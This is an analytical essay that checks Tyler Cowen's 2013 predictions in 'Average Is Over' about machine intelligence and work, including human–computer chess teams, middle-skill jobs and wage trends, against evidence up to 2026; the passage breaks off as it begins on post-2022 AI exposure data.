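# Tyler Cowen's 2013 predictions on machine intelligence and work in "Average Is Over", scored against the evidence

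## What did the book predict about machines and work, and by when?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, published *Average Is Over*, a book about American work in an age of capable computers, in September 2013. His central forecast is that a minority of workers who are good at working with intelligent machines will grow rich, while pay for most of the others stands still or falls. Chess, which he used to play at master level, gave him his main model of how people and machines would work together. The book followed *The Great Stagnation* (2011), in which he argued that America had used up its easy sources of growth, including free land and abundant labor. Price, who interviewed him for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in 2022, introduced him as faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason.

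The recession of 2008–09 had formally ended four years before the book came out, but the job market was still weak. Cowen opened with young people's wages and unemployment. After inflation, young high school graduates had earned 11 percent more in 2000 than they did over a decade later, and the wages of young people with four-year degrees had dropped by more than 5 percent. About one in ten young college graduates was out of work. McBain (2013), in *Why the future will be unfair*, reported that American men's median income had also fallen between 1969 and 2009, by anywhere from 9 to 28 percent, depending on whom one asks. Cowen used a figure of about 28 percent, the top of that range, in a passage that Gene Callahan quotes in a review for the Kirk Center.

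A slump that deep would hold down pay and hiring for some years whatever computers were doing, but Cowen thought the damage would last. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Your New Robot Overlords*, he called the financial crash a one-time event that revealed an older problem: "a lot of workers had been overemployed relative to their skills". According to *Average is Over*, a summary of the book on the business site Commoncog, employers cut many middle-skill jobs in the crisis and realised that they had not needed them. Technology and outsourcing let employers manage without those jobs, so the jobs would not return. On this account, the recovery should not have helped the workers who had held them. If their pay and hiring later picked up strongly, then some of the numbers Cowen started from reflected a bad recession and not a new kind of economy.

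### From better machines to a thinner middle

Cowen used "machine intelligence" to mean any software or device that does work that once required human thought, such as Google search or GPS routing, whether or not anyone calls it AI. His examples in the opening chapter include IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, driverless cars being tested in Nevada, and programs that wrote up baseball games or graded student essays. He conceded that Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, was often obtuse, but expected it to improve rapidly. He thought progress would last because processors were still getting faster and because software needed far fewer permissions than medicine, so a small team could build a product before anyone had the right to stop it.

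The book's central economic claim is that when machines make many things more cheaply, the benefits "will go to that which is scarce", a line quoted in Farnam Street's blog post *Average Is Over*. Suppose a program cuts the cost of preparing a tax return by nine tenths. Any firm can buy the program, so competition turns most of the saving into lower prices, and a clerk who can only do what the program does has no skill left to sell. Anything scarce that the program still needs keeps its price or rises in price. Cowen listed three things as scarce: good land and natural resources, intellectual property (including good ideas about what to produce), and skilled labor of an unusual kind. He considered unskilled labor plentiful because more countries were joining the world economy. He also considered plain capital plentiful, meaning money in the bank or in government bonds, because such savings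 were earning zero or less after inflation. That evidence reflected interest rates in the early 2010s, which could change.

Cowen's argument divides workers into those who complement machines, because the machines make their labor more valuable, and those whom machines replace. He expected more and more people to fall clearly into one group or the other, and told those in the second group to fix the mismatch. People who aren't programmers can also complement machines. Someone who knows which advertisement will hold a reader's attention, or what shape of phone will sell, adds value to the technology, and Cowen thought marketing would be a central trade of the new economy. Callahan cites a more literal example from the book, in which the US Air Force needed about 168 people working in the background to keep one unmanned Predator drone in the air for a day.

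Cowen expected employers to get better at measuring workers' value, and to do so with "a sometimes oppressive precision", a phrase quoted in Brookings' review *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?*. In a September 2013 NPR interview, Central Florida Public Media's *Tired Of Inequality?*, he compared the result to a credit score that follows a worker from job to job and is hard to repair after an early failure. He used the term "hyper-meritocracy" for an economy in which employers measure each worker's value closely and pay accordingly.

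Close measurement rewards reliability as well as intelligence. Charles Murray explains why in *The Smart Set*, published in the Claremont Review of Books. When a team's work is tightly linked, one careless member can spoil a valuable chain of production, so hiring a risky person without a good overseer "simply isn't worth it, no matter how low the wage". Economists say such a worker has zero marginal product, meaning that the worker adds nothing to output. These workers can't find a job by accepting lower pay, as less useful workers can in an ordinary market.

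The Brookings reviewer doubted that the system would be as meritocratic as its name suggests. Cowen expected success to depend on self-motivation rather than family background, and he did not consider social networks. If rich and poor live in separate places and share few institutions, many able people may never reach an employer who would assess them fairly. This objection affects who ends up in the top group but does not contradict the forecast of a split.

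Murray, following Cowen, argues that mid-paid jobs would go before low-paid ones because computers were set to take over moderately difficult office work, while nobody was close to doing without electricians. His example is the airline reservations agent, whose job a better Siri would end. At the same time, high earners spend money on coaches, cleaners and therapists, so low-paid and middling service work grows, and people whom machines displace from factories move into it. Economists call this pattern labor-market polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs both grow at the expense of those in between.

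Cowen's previous book, *The Great Stagnation*, blamed slow technological progress for the typical household's flat living standards, as Matthew Yglesias pointed out in the Slate article *Average Is Over* (2013), but the new book predicted that fast progress would produce much the same result. Both claims can be true if the typical household's fortunes depend less on the speed of progress than on who owns or supplies what is scarce.

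Machines were also only one of three forces that Cowen named, along with globalization and the split of the economy into very dynamic and very stagnant sectors. Callahan found the book's case against blaming trade convincing and notes Cowen's figure that imports from China made up only about 1.3 percent of American spending. Still, with three possible causes, a thinner middle would not by itself show that machines caused it.

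### The forecasts and their dates

Cowen attached few dates to his predictions. His broadest forecasts are at the start of the closing chapter, and the horizon usually given for them, twenty to forty years, is a reviewer's own wording in *Cowen, Average Is Over* (2013), on the blog Reading the Markets. The passage Murray quotes from the opening of that chapter contains no date. Yglesias took the forecast to cover the next generation, and Murray, writing about electricians and surgeons who use computers well, thought of "a decade or two". Cowen's last paragraph, reproduced in Truthdig's *One Man's Brave New World*, gives only "one day soon". Twenty to forty years is therefore only a reasonable working horizon. It runs from 2033 to 2053, and by December 2026 about two thirds of the time to the near end and one third of the time to the far end had passed.

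One claim has a much earlier deadline. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on the blog of IdeaFestival, a festival of talks, reports him as believing that 20 percent of the population would have incomes equivalent to those of today's millionaires "in the next decade". The post is undated, but it quotes Joseph Stromberg's review of the book for the Future of Freedom Foundation, so it is later than that review, and the decade can hardly have ended before late 2023. If the claim failed, that would be weak evidence against Cowen, because the wording is secondhand, the share of people and the speed are both bolder than anything in the closing chapter, and "millionaire" usually describes wealth rather than annual income. Cowen also told NPR that the world's best education would be available online and free, which would give poorer people a way into the top group, but he set no date for it in that interview.

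The table gives the five forecasts about machines and work. The page numbers are those of the 2013 edition.

| Forecast | Cowen's wording | Horizon | A fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer middle-skill jobs | "fewer jobs in middle-skill, white-collar clerical, administrative, and sales occupations" (pp. 38–40) | No date; already under way in 2013, with "a long ways to run" | Do these occupations lose share of employment while higher-paid and lower-paid ones gain it? |
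| A large wealthy minority | "10 to 15 percent of the citizenry is extremely wealthy" (pp. 228–230) | Twenty to forty years, on a reviewer's reading | Does the share of people above a fixed high line of income or wealth, after inflation, climb toward 10 to 15 percent? |
| Flat or falling pay for much of the rest | "stagnant or maybe even falling wages in dollar terms" (pp. 228–230); falling real wages (p. 258) | Twenty to forty years, on the same reading | Does pay after inflation for low and middle earners stay flat or fall across booms and slumps together? |
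| High pay for those who work well with computers | "your wage and labor market prospects are likely to be cheery" (chapter 1) | No date; already under way in 2013 | Do people with a known skill at using machines gain more than similar workers without it? |
| Human–computer teams as the pattern of work | "a good metaphor" for much of the future job market, in an interview that Farnam Street quotes; also chapter 5, "Our Freestyle Future" | No date | Do people working with programs beat programs working alone, in ordinary jobs, and does the advantage last? |

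Some of these predictions need more precise wording before they can be tested against data. "In dollar terms" is ambiguous, but pay after inflation is the fairer measure. A closing summary on p. 258, transcribed in the blog post *Average is Ever (6) Stark Vision* (2014), refers to real wages. If pay before adjusting for inflation stayed flat through twenty years of ordinary inflation, living standards would collapse, which the passage does not seem to predict. Evidence that people are content would not refute the forecast, because Cowen expected cheap entertainment and cheap education to let many people live well on flat pay. Econlib's *Tyler Cowen on Inequality, the Future, and Average is Over*, a listening guide to an interview about the book, notes that he described himself as a "happiness optimist" and a "revenue pessimist".

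"Extremely wealthy" is even less precise, since Cowen set no threshold for it. He told NPR that Americans would talk about "the 15 percent" instead of the one percent, which suggests a group far larger than today's very rich and presumably less rich on average. According to the listening guide, he expected a bimodal distribution of income, with two humps and a dip between them. That is a stricter claim than rising inequality, because the gap between top and bottom can widen without a second hump forming.

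The forecast about people who work well with computers has a different problem, which is that it may be true by definition. If a complement is anyone whose labor the machine makes more valuable, then complements will tend to earn more whatever happens. The forecast can be tested only if one can first identify the skilled users, by a test or by their record, and then look at their pay. It also classifies whole workers, although a single job usually contains some tasks that a program takes over and others that it makes more productive, so an accountant, for example, may fall on both sides of Cowen's line.

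Callahan complained that Cowen was too confident that the trends of the time would continue. This is a fair warning about the wage forecasts, which extrapolate from a bad stretch of data. It applies less to the forecast about teams, which Cowen based on chess games in which a person with a program could still beat a program alone.

### The verdicts

Cowen also predicted that poorer Americans would move to cheaper housing in low-tax places, that politicians would protect benefits for the old while cutting aid to the poor, and that the country would stay calm through it all, a forecast that The Economist thought "too sanguine"; the scoring covers machines and work and leaves these aside. It uses five verdicts:

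- Borne out: what Cowen described has happened, at roughly the size he gave and, where he named a cause, with good evidence for that cause.
- Partly borne out: the direction is right but the size or the cause is not, or one part of the forecast holds and another fails.
- Not borne out so far: the evidence to date runs against the forecast. Where the date has already passed, the verdict is final.
- Too early: the date is still ahead and the evidence so far fits both success and failure.
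- Too vague to score: the wording has no threshold, or no meaning definite enough for any result to count against it.

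## Did human–computer chess teams prove a good model of work?

Freestyle chess lets players use any help they like, including several chess engines, which are programs that analyse positions and choose moves. It grew out of an experiment Garry Kasparov started in 1998. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but they drew 3–3 a month later, when each had a PC running an engine. Kasparov lost his advantage in tactical calculation because the engines did it for both players.

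Cowen's best-known example is an online tournament in June 2005, which two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, about a thousand points below the grandmasters in the field. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2.5–1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from engines and a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the specialised Hydra chess machines, with 16 and 32 processors, had already been eliminated.

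The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on, and divided the analysis between them. When one of them found a strong line, they compared different engines' evaluations of it, mainly Shredder's and Fritz's. In the one decisive game of the final, their 16th move came from a correspondence game that Stephen had found months before, and he had already tested the opening in hundreds of games. At move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first, because another one suited their plan better.

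Farnam Street draws four lessons from Cowen's account:

- Teams of people and computers are the best teams.
- The person working with the machine need not be an expert in the task.
- Below some level of skill, adding a person makes the team worse than the machine alone.
- Knowing one's limits matters more than it used to.

In an interview quoted there, Cowen said that very strong players are too tempted to override the engine. Good operators ran two or three engines and looked more closely at positions where the engines disagreed. This is an efficient use of limited time, because checking a move that good engines agree on will rarely change it, whereas a disagreement means at least one of them may be wrong. Cowen called "knowing what questions to ask" the important human skill.

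The second lesson is easy to overstate. Cramton and Stephen were weak players by grandmaster standards, but they were experts on engines, and Stephen was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Some later winners knew a great deal about both chess and engines. Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the event in 2006 and again in 2007, the second time with his wife Iweta, an international master. Martin Ford (2015) pointed out in *Rise of the Robots* that Cowen's own book quotes an insider who called the very best players "genetic freaks". If that is right, Freestyle chess may be a fair model for Cowen's well-paid minority, but it offers little to workers who lose routine jobs to machines.

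### Were the teams better than the engines?

A tournament win rests on a few games, and the order of finish can change from one week to the next. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in a qualifying event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), but then finished sixth in the final.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, collected 850 performances from the eight main Freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008, each with at least 100 moves. He compared them with 849 performances by engines playing without people in the same years. About half of these came from international computer competitions and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. Regan then had a newer engine, Stockfish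 4, analyse every position and judge the moves in three ways:

- Move-matching: how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish.
- Raw error: how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's choices, on average.
- Scaled error: the same average, adjusted for how far ahead one side was, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions.

On move-matching, the Freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than an equal share because the engines in the CEGT matches did so well. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in thinking time.

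The measures can give different results because move-matching counts all mismatches equally, whether the move does no harm or loses the game. A team that usually found the best move but sometimes made a serious mistake would do better on move-matching than on the other two measures. Regan's results therefore support the claim that teams often played extremely well, but not that they were more accurate than engines on every measure.

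### How a useful partner becomes redundant

Cowen doubted that the advantage would last. In November 2013, two months after the book came out, he discussed the question in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, a post on his own blog. He listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine:

1. Steer the engine away from unpromising lines, so that it spends its time on better ones.
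2. Notice where engines disagree and have them look deeper there.
3. Manage the clock by deciding which moves deserve more thought.
4. Prepare a trap for an opposing engine whose stored opening moves are known.

Cowen thought that the first, third and fourth would become harder to exploit as engines improved. A stronger engine wastes less time on bad lines, for example, so a person has less to correct. Checking for disagreement would remain useful for longer, but people would have to search deeper to find any that mattered. They would also find it harder to decide which engine to trust, because near-perfect engines would have few recognisable weaknesses, such as older engines' tendency to misjudge blocked pawns.

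People also needed time to improve on an engine's play. Citing a discussion among players on an online forum, Cowen reported that the best teams still beat engines at ninety minutes per game around 2008, but perhaps no longer did by 2013. People still helped when they had a day per move, but had long been useless at a minute per game. He then imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans and adds value for thirteen years, although each year it takes longer to improve on the program's work. Then, he wrote, the worker's marginal product suddenly drops to zero.

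Chess ratings show how this can happen while the team keeps improving. Under the Elo system, a player who is D points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The ratings below are invented.

| Engine alone | Engine with a human | Human's contribution | Team's expected score against the same engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 2900 | 100 points | 0.64 |
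| 3000 | 3040 | 40 points | 0.56 |
| 3200 | 3210 | 10 points | 0.51 |
| 3300 | 3300 | 0 points | 0.50 |

From the first row to the last, the team gains 400 points, and its expected score against the original 2800 engine rises from 0.64 to about 0.95. The team improves steadily compared with its own past, but an employer deciding whether to keep paying the human would care about the third column, which falls to zero.

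### What happened after 2013

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 tested this directly. Thirty entrants played one another at ninety minutes per game plus fifteen seconds per move, and could choose before each round whether to play as a human–computer team or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 to 42.5 in the 96 games between them. That is a score of 0.557, or an advantage of about 40 Elo points.

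Part of the teams' lead came from luck, because they had the white pieces in 54 of the 96 games. Giving both colours equal weight cuts the advantage to about 30 points, and chance could account for much of that over so few games. Teams only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws, against the engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful hardware. The overall winner was still a team, led by Anson Williams of England, which scored 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). People probably still helped a little at this speed in 2014, slightly later than Cowen's forum sources had suggested.

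By 2017 teams' advantage over engines had almost disappeared. A player known as Ozymandias calculated performance ratings during that year's $20,000 tournament and posted them in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds, among entrants who had played most of their games, two engine accounts ranked highest, at 2600 and 2594, and the best team had 2589. These are one participant's figures, with some results adjusted for disconnections and mouse slips, and an 11-point gap is too small to show that engines were better. In a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that a team played better than an engine, but by so little that it had become "a moot point".

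Another participant in that thread, Thomas Zipproth, observed that most wins came from errors in the stored opening moves or from games against the few weak entrants. He warned that with so many draws, a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could decide the standings. People had become a risk during the game, though they were still useful before it because someone had to prepare the engines' openings. The server that hosted both events later closed, and its administrator's forum signature lists it as suspended.

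People should have remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. In 2017, Jon Edwards, an American who went on to win the 32nd world championship in 2022, could still beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new 12th move that he had prepared in advance and that engines missed unless they searched deeply. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that the newest engines had since changed everything. He took the world title with only two wins, one of them from a clerical error, whereas in 1996 he had won a strong event with nine more wins than losses. The next world championship ended in 2025 with ten joint champions.

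Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that, by November 2025, about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws. Organisers were about to try a scoring system that distinguishes one kind of draw from another, so that tournaments could have a winner.

Draws on this scale show that people no longer gain much over one another, though they may still add something. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw no matter who chose the moves. Draws were becoming more common long before engines took over. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 percent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25 percent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's title matches. Chess therefore has a ceiling, as does preparing a tax return, which can only be correct.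 Some work, such as advertising, has no such ceiling because a better advertisement can always sell more.

### Did the model encourage complacency?

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, called it irresponsible to use chess teams to reassure people about jobs, because engines were obviously going to keep improving. Branwen estimated that people remained useful partners for barely a decade in chess and for a year at most in Go. The chess estimate fits the tournament record fairly well, at least for games lasting a few hours.

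The accusation is less fair to the book, in which Cowen raised the possibility himself. A 2013 review in The American Interest listed five stages that he expected many industries to go through, the fourth being "Machine becomes expert; human adds little." *Average is Over: Review and Summary Notes*, an online summary, quotes a passage in which he asks what human partners could still add to a nearly perfect program. An extract from the book in the collection *Freestyle chess* also describes how the useful skill had already changed. In the late 1990s grandmasters supplied the strategy that engines lacked, but by 2004–2007 people who understood the programs had the advantage. Still, Cowen presented the teams in interviews as a good metaphor for much of the future job market. He gave no estimate of how long the partnership would last, which readers would have needed to know if they took the metaphor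 as career advice.

New Savanna (2022) raised a different objection, that Cowen generalised too readily from chess, a finite game with fixed rules, to work, which is mostly open-ended. The post supported this by claiming that computers understood language less well than six-year-olds, which is no longer true. The basic point still holds, because in many jobs people must also decide what counts as a good result. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had themselves generalised from chess when doing so favoured people.

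### Teams outside the tournament hall

The skill that Cowen prized, comparing the answers of several engines and choosing the best, seemed to Ford uncomfortably close to what IBM's Watson did when it ran hundreds of searches and ranked the results. If so, a machine could take over the operator's job as well.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested something close to this with simulated players. They paired a program trained to play like a strong amateur with one that had learned only by playing itself. A third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed. On their own, the two players scored 0.40 and 0.35 against the same opponent. With a strong chess engine as manager, the pair scored 0.48, and letting that engine search much deeper raised the score only to about 0.50. A manager that had learned from game results which player's move to choose,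 without being taught the rules of chess, scored 0.54.

This supports Cowen's view that knowing one's partners can matter more than knowing the task. It also supports Ford, since the best manager was a program. When the researchers made the machine player much stronger than the human-like one, neither manager did better than the machine alone. An idealised manager that could simulate the outcome of each choice still did better, so the weaker player sometimes gave better advice, but the few positions where it did were hard to find.

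*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people had been better than the AI and to hurt where the AI had been better. Results were also worse for tasks that involved making decisions than for tasks that involved creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before current models, but the pattern matches the chess record. A human partner who is clearly weaker than the machine usually lowers the result, because people can't reliably tell when to overrule it.

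## Did the middle of the American labor market thin out?

In support of Cowen's forecast, the Brookings review of the book cited evidence that mid-wage occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the jobs lost in the downturn, and low-wage jobs for 73 percent of those added in the recovery up to then. Hiring did not continue that way. The number of full-time employees rose by 16.7 million between the third quarter of 2013 and the third quarter of 2026, and managerial and professional occupations, the best-paid group, accounted for 14.9 million of the increase.

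### Growth at one end only

The table compares those two quarters, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) and the bureau's release for 2013. The last column adjusts for a rise of about 44 percent in consumer prices.

| Occupation group | Share of full-time employees, 2013 | Share, 2026 | Change in number | Median weekly pay, 2013 | Change in median pay after inflation |
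|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | 39.5% | 46.3% | +36% | $1,116 | +4% |
| Construction, maintenance and farming | 10.3% | 9.4% | +6% | $744 | +10% |
| Sales and office | 22.2% | 17.9% | −6% | $655 | +11% |
| Production and transportation | 13.4% | 13.1% | +13% | $633 | +7% |
| Service | 14.6% | 13.3% | +5% | $490 | +15% |

Sales and office work shrank, as Cowen forecast. But polarization also requires low-paid work to gain share, and service occupations, the lowest paid, grew more slowly than total employment. The table leaves out part-time workers, but there were about 24 million of them in both years, so their omission doesn't hide a boom in low-paid work.

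Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, also found that the labor market had stopped polarizing, because employment had fallen in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations while it grew in highly paid ones. The result appeared on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Facts about U.S. employment* (2025).

Machines caused part of these shifts. Deming and colleagues report that the share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had risen by more than half since 2010, mainly through software and computing jobs. Retail sales employment had fallen by 25 percent in a decade, probably because online retail had improved. Online shopping seems to have moved some of that work to transportation and material moving, which includes drivers and warehouse hands. Full-time jobs in that group grew by 29 percent between 2013 and 2026. In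 2013 they paid about the same as sales and office work.

The cause of the decline among office clerks is less certain. Software that handles bookkeeping and scheduling would produce it, but so would sending the work abroad, and Cowen named globalization as a second force.

The change was not especially fast either. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, a later version of the study by Deming, Ong and Summers, found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period it measured, going back to 1880. Cowen's forecast about middle-skill jobs was partly right. The clerical and sales jobs he named did shrink as a share of employment, but only jobs at the top gained share.

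### Pay rose fastest at the bottom

Cowen also wrote that "pay is not rising for the jobs in between" (quoted in *Cowen, Average Is Over*). That fairly described the years before the book. After inflation, the median full-time employee earned slightly less in the third quarter of 2013 than in the third quarter of 2004. By the third quarter of 2026, however, the median was 11 percent higher than in 2013. It rose about 9 percent by the end of 2019 and has risen about 2 percent since.

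Cowen opened the book with young people's wages, which recovered even more. Median pay for full-time employees aged 20 to 24 rose from $454 a week to $802, or about 23 percent after inflation. The recession evidently caused much of the weakness in the figures he started from.

Part of the rise in the overall median came from a more educated workforce. Among full-time employees aged 25 and over, the share with at least a bachelor's degree grew from 39 to 48 percent. Within most education groups, real median pay rose much less than the overall median. It grew about 5 percent for people who had only finished high school, 6 percent for those with some college and 4 percent for college graduates, which is close to stagnation over thirteen years. The exception was people who had not finished high school, whose pay rose 19 percent. The comparison is imperfect because people who stop at high school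 today may differ from those who did so in 2013, but it makes Cowen's forecast look less wrong than the overall median does.

Inequality among employees also moved in a direction that he had not predicted.

| Position in the pay distribution | Weekly pay, 2013 | Weekly pay, 2026 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent earn less | $370 | $634 | +19% |
| 25 percent earn less | $509 | $849 | +16% |
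| Median | $771 | $1,232 | +11% |
| 75 percent earn less | $1,221 | $1,908 | +9% |
| 90 percent earn less | $1,886 | $2,919 | +8% |

Economists often summarise such a table with the 90/10 ratio, which is the wage that 90 percent of workers earn less than, divided by the wage that 10 percent earn less than. The ratio fell from 5.10 to 4.60, or by about 10 percent. Economists call this narrowing "wage compression", and it can happen without anyone's pay falling. If low wages rise by 10 percent and high wages by 2 percent, for example, the ratio falls by about 7 percent (1.02/1.10 = 0.927).

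Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that rapid wage growth at the bottom after the height of the pandemic offset about a third of the previous four decades' rise in the 90/10 wage gap, measured in logarithms. They attribute this to competition between employers. When a cook can easily leave for a warehouse that pays two dollars an hour more, the restaurant has to raise its pay or lose the cook. They found that, among young workers without college degrees, the chance of leaving a job had come to depend more strongly on its wage. The gains went mainly to people who changed employers, which fits this explanation, since a general rise in the value of low-paid work would also have raised the pay of those who stayed.

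Other factors may have contributed. The introduction to Markus' Academy's *Unexpected Compression*, a talk by David Autor, mentions illness from Long COVID as a cause of labor shortages. It also suggests that white-collar staff may have taken part of their reward as flexible hours and work from home, which wage data don't include. If so, the wage gap narrowed more than the gap in total rewards.

The narrowing has mostly lasted. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube followed hourly wages through November 2025 and found that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains. Adjusting for workers' age, education and gender made the measured narrowing larger. But real pay at the tenth percentile barely grew during 2025, and Dube warned that low-paid workers' gains would be the most vulnerable if hiring slowed. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, median pay rose by 0.5 percent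 in managerial and professional work and by 2 percent in service work, so the gap between those groups did not widen again. Prices rose by 3.5 percent, so real pay fell in both groups.

If Autor and colleagues are right about where the compression came from, machines did not cause it. The compression also doesn't show that Cowen was wrong about how machines affect low wages, because computers may have pushed those wages down throughout while a shortage of workers pushed them up by more. His forecast of flat or falling pay for much of the country has not come true so far. The latest figures are its best support in some time, since the real median fell by about 2 percent in a year.

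### How large did the top become?

Cowen expected 10 to 15 percent of Americans to be extremely wealthy. A simple test using income is to see whether more people now earn above a level that was high in 2013, adjusted for inflation. In 2013 a tenth of full-time employees earned more than $1,886 a week, which is about $2,710 in 2026 money, or $141,000 a year. By 2026 about 13 percent earned more than that. That figure is a straight-line estimate between the published percentiles, and the true share is probably a little lower because there are fewer earners at higher pay levels. The change is in the direction Cowen predicted, but $141,000 a year is a comfortable salary rather than extreme wealth.

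The second hump Cowen expected in the income distribution has not appeared among these employees. Between the 10th and 25th percentiles, each $100 range of weekly pay contains about 7 percent of them. That share falls to 6.5 percent between the 25th percentile and the median, 3.7 percent between the median and the 75th percentile, and 1.5 percent between the 75th and 90th percentiles. Percentiles this far apart could hide a small hump, and the survey excludes the self-employed and investment income, which matter most at the very top.

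The trend in family income is more encouraging. Rose and Winship (2026), in *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper-Middle Class*, drew class boundaries at fixed levels of real income and found that the upper-middle class grew from 10 percent of families in 1979 to 31 percent in 2024. The core middle class shrank because families moved up out of it. In June they defended fixed boundaries in Civitas Outlook's *The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper-Middle Class* (2026). They argued that if the boundaries rise with everyone's income, doubling all incomes would make it no easier to enter the middle class. They cited a Pew Research Center analysis in which the lower-income group grew between 1971 and 2023 even though its average income rose 55 percent.

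This argument is persuasive on whether most families became poorer, but it is less useful as a test of Cowen's forecast, which was about wages. Klebanov (2026), in *How dual incomes and the tech boom turned the upper middle class*, attributed part of the rise to families with two earners. A couple can cross the line because both partners now work, even if neither one's wage has risen. Most of the period also came before 2013, when Cowen published his forecast.

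Fortune (2026) granted that the claim had "substantial merit" but replied that no income chart could explain why Americans feel as they do. A more concrete version of that reply is that some things, above all houses in good places, go to the highest bidder, so what a family can buy depends partly on its position relative to others. By 2022 the median home cost more than 4.6 times the median family's income, according to the ABA Banking Journal's summary of the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances.

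That survey also shows that gains in income and wealth followed different patterns between 2019 and 2022. After inflation, median family income rose by 3 percent and mean income by 15 percent, so the largest gains were near the top. Median net worth, meaning what a family owns minus what it owes, rose by 37 percent, and mean net worth by 23 percent. Wealthy families may still have gained far more money, because a smaller percentage of a large fortune can be a larger sum. These three years included the pandemic, and neither result measures the share of families above a fixed level of wealth. It is too early to judge the forecast of a large, very wealthy minority.

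On its plain reading, the prediction that 20 percent of the population would have the incomes of millionaires within a decade was wrong. Nine in ten full-time employees earn less than about $152,000 a year, so far fewer than a fifth of Americans receive a million. Another reading is that a millionaire is someone with a million dollars in savings, which would pay $40,000 a year at an interest rate of 4 percent. The median full-time employee earned almost exactly that in 2013, so on this reading the prediction had already come true when Cowen made it and is of no use as a forecast.

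### Did employers want the laid-off workers back?

According to The Washington Examiner, Cowen argued that many people who lost their jobs after the financial crisis had zero marginal product, meaning they added nothing to output, and that employers would not replace them. This is a stronger claim than saying their skills were out of date.

The number of full-time employees fell from 108.2 million at the end of 2007 to 98.1 million in early 2010. It had recovered only to 104.5 million when the book appeared, and reached 113.9 million four years later. These totals do not track individuals, so some of the people laid off may never have worked again while younger people took the new jobs. But employers had use for many more workers than they had kept in 2010. After the pandemic, they also bid up the wages of young people without degrees, which they would have had little reason to do if such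 workers commonly added nothing to output.

Unemployment was low again in late 2026. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put the November rate at 4.0 percent overall and 5.0 percent for people over 25 who had not finished high school. About 1.9 million people, roughly 1 percent of the labor force, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

The 4.0 percent unemployment rate makes the economy look somewhat better than it was. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. The share of the population in work fell from 59.6 to 59.3 percent over the same period. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, and including them would raise the rate to about 7 percent. Some of them may be workers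 whom no employer wants, but they could equally be carers, people in poor health or people who live far from suitable jobs.

A weaker version of Cowen's claim survives. Many workers may have had zero marginal product in 2009 because of the slump, just as a waiter in an empty restaurant, however good, adds nothing to its output until customers return. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that these workers would stay unproductive after the slump.

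### Jobs exposed to AI since 2022

Most of the evidence so far concerns older software. The best-known evidence on newer systems comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use records from the payroll company ADP to track employment since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that current AI could do or speed up.

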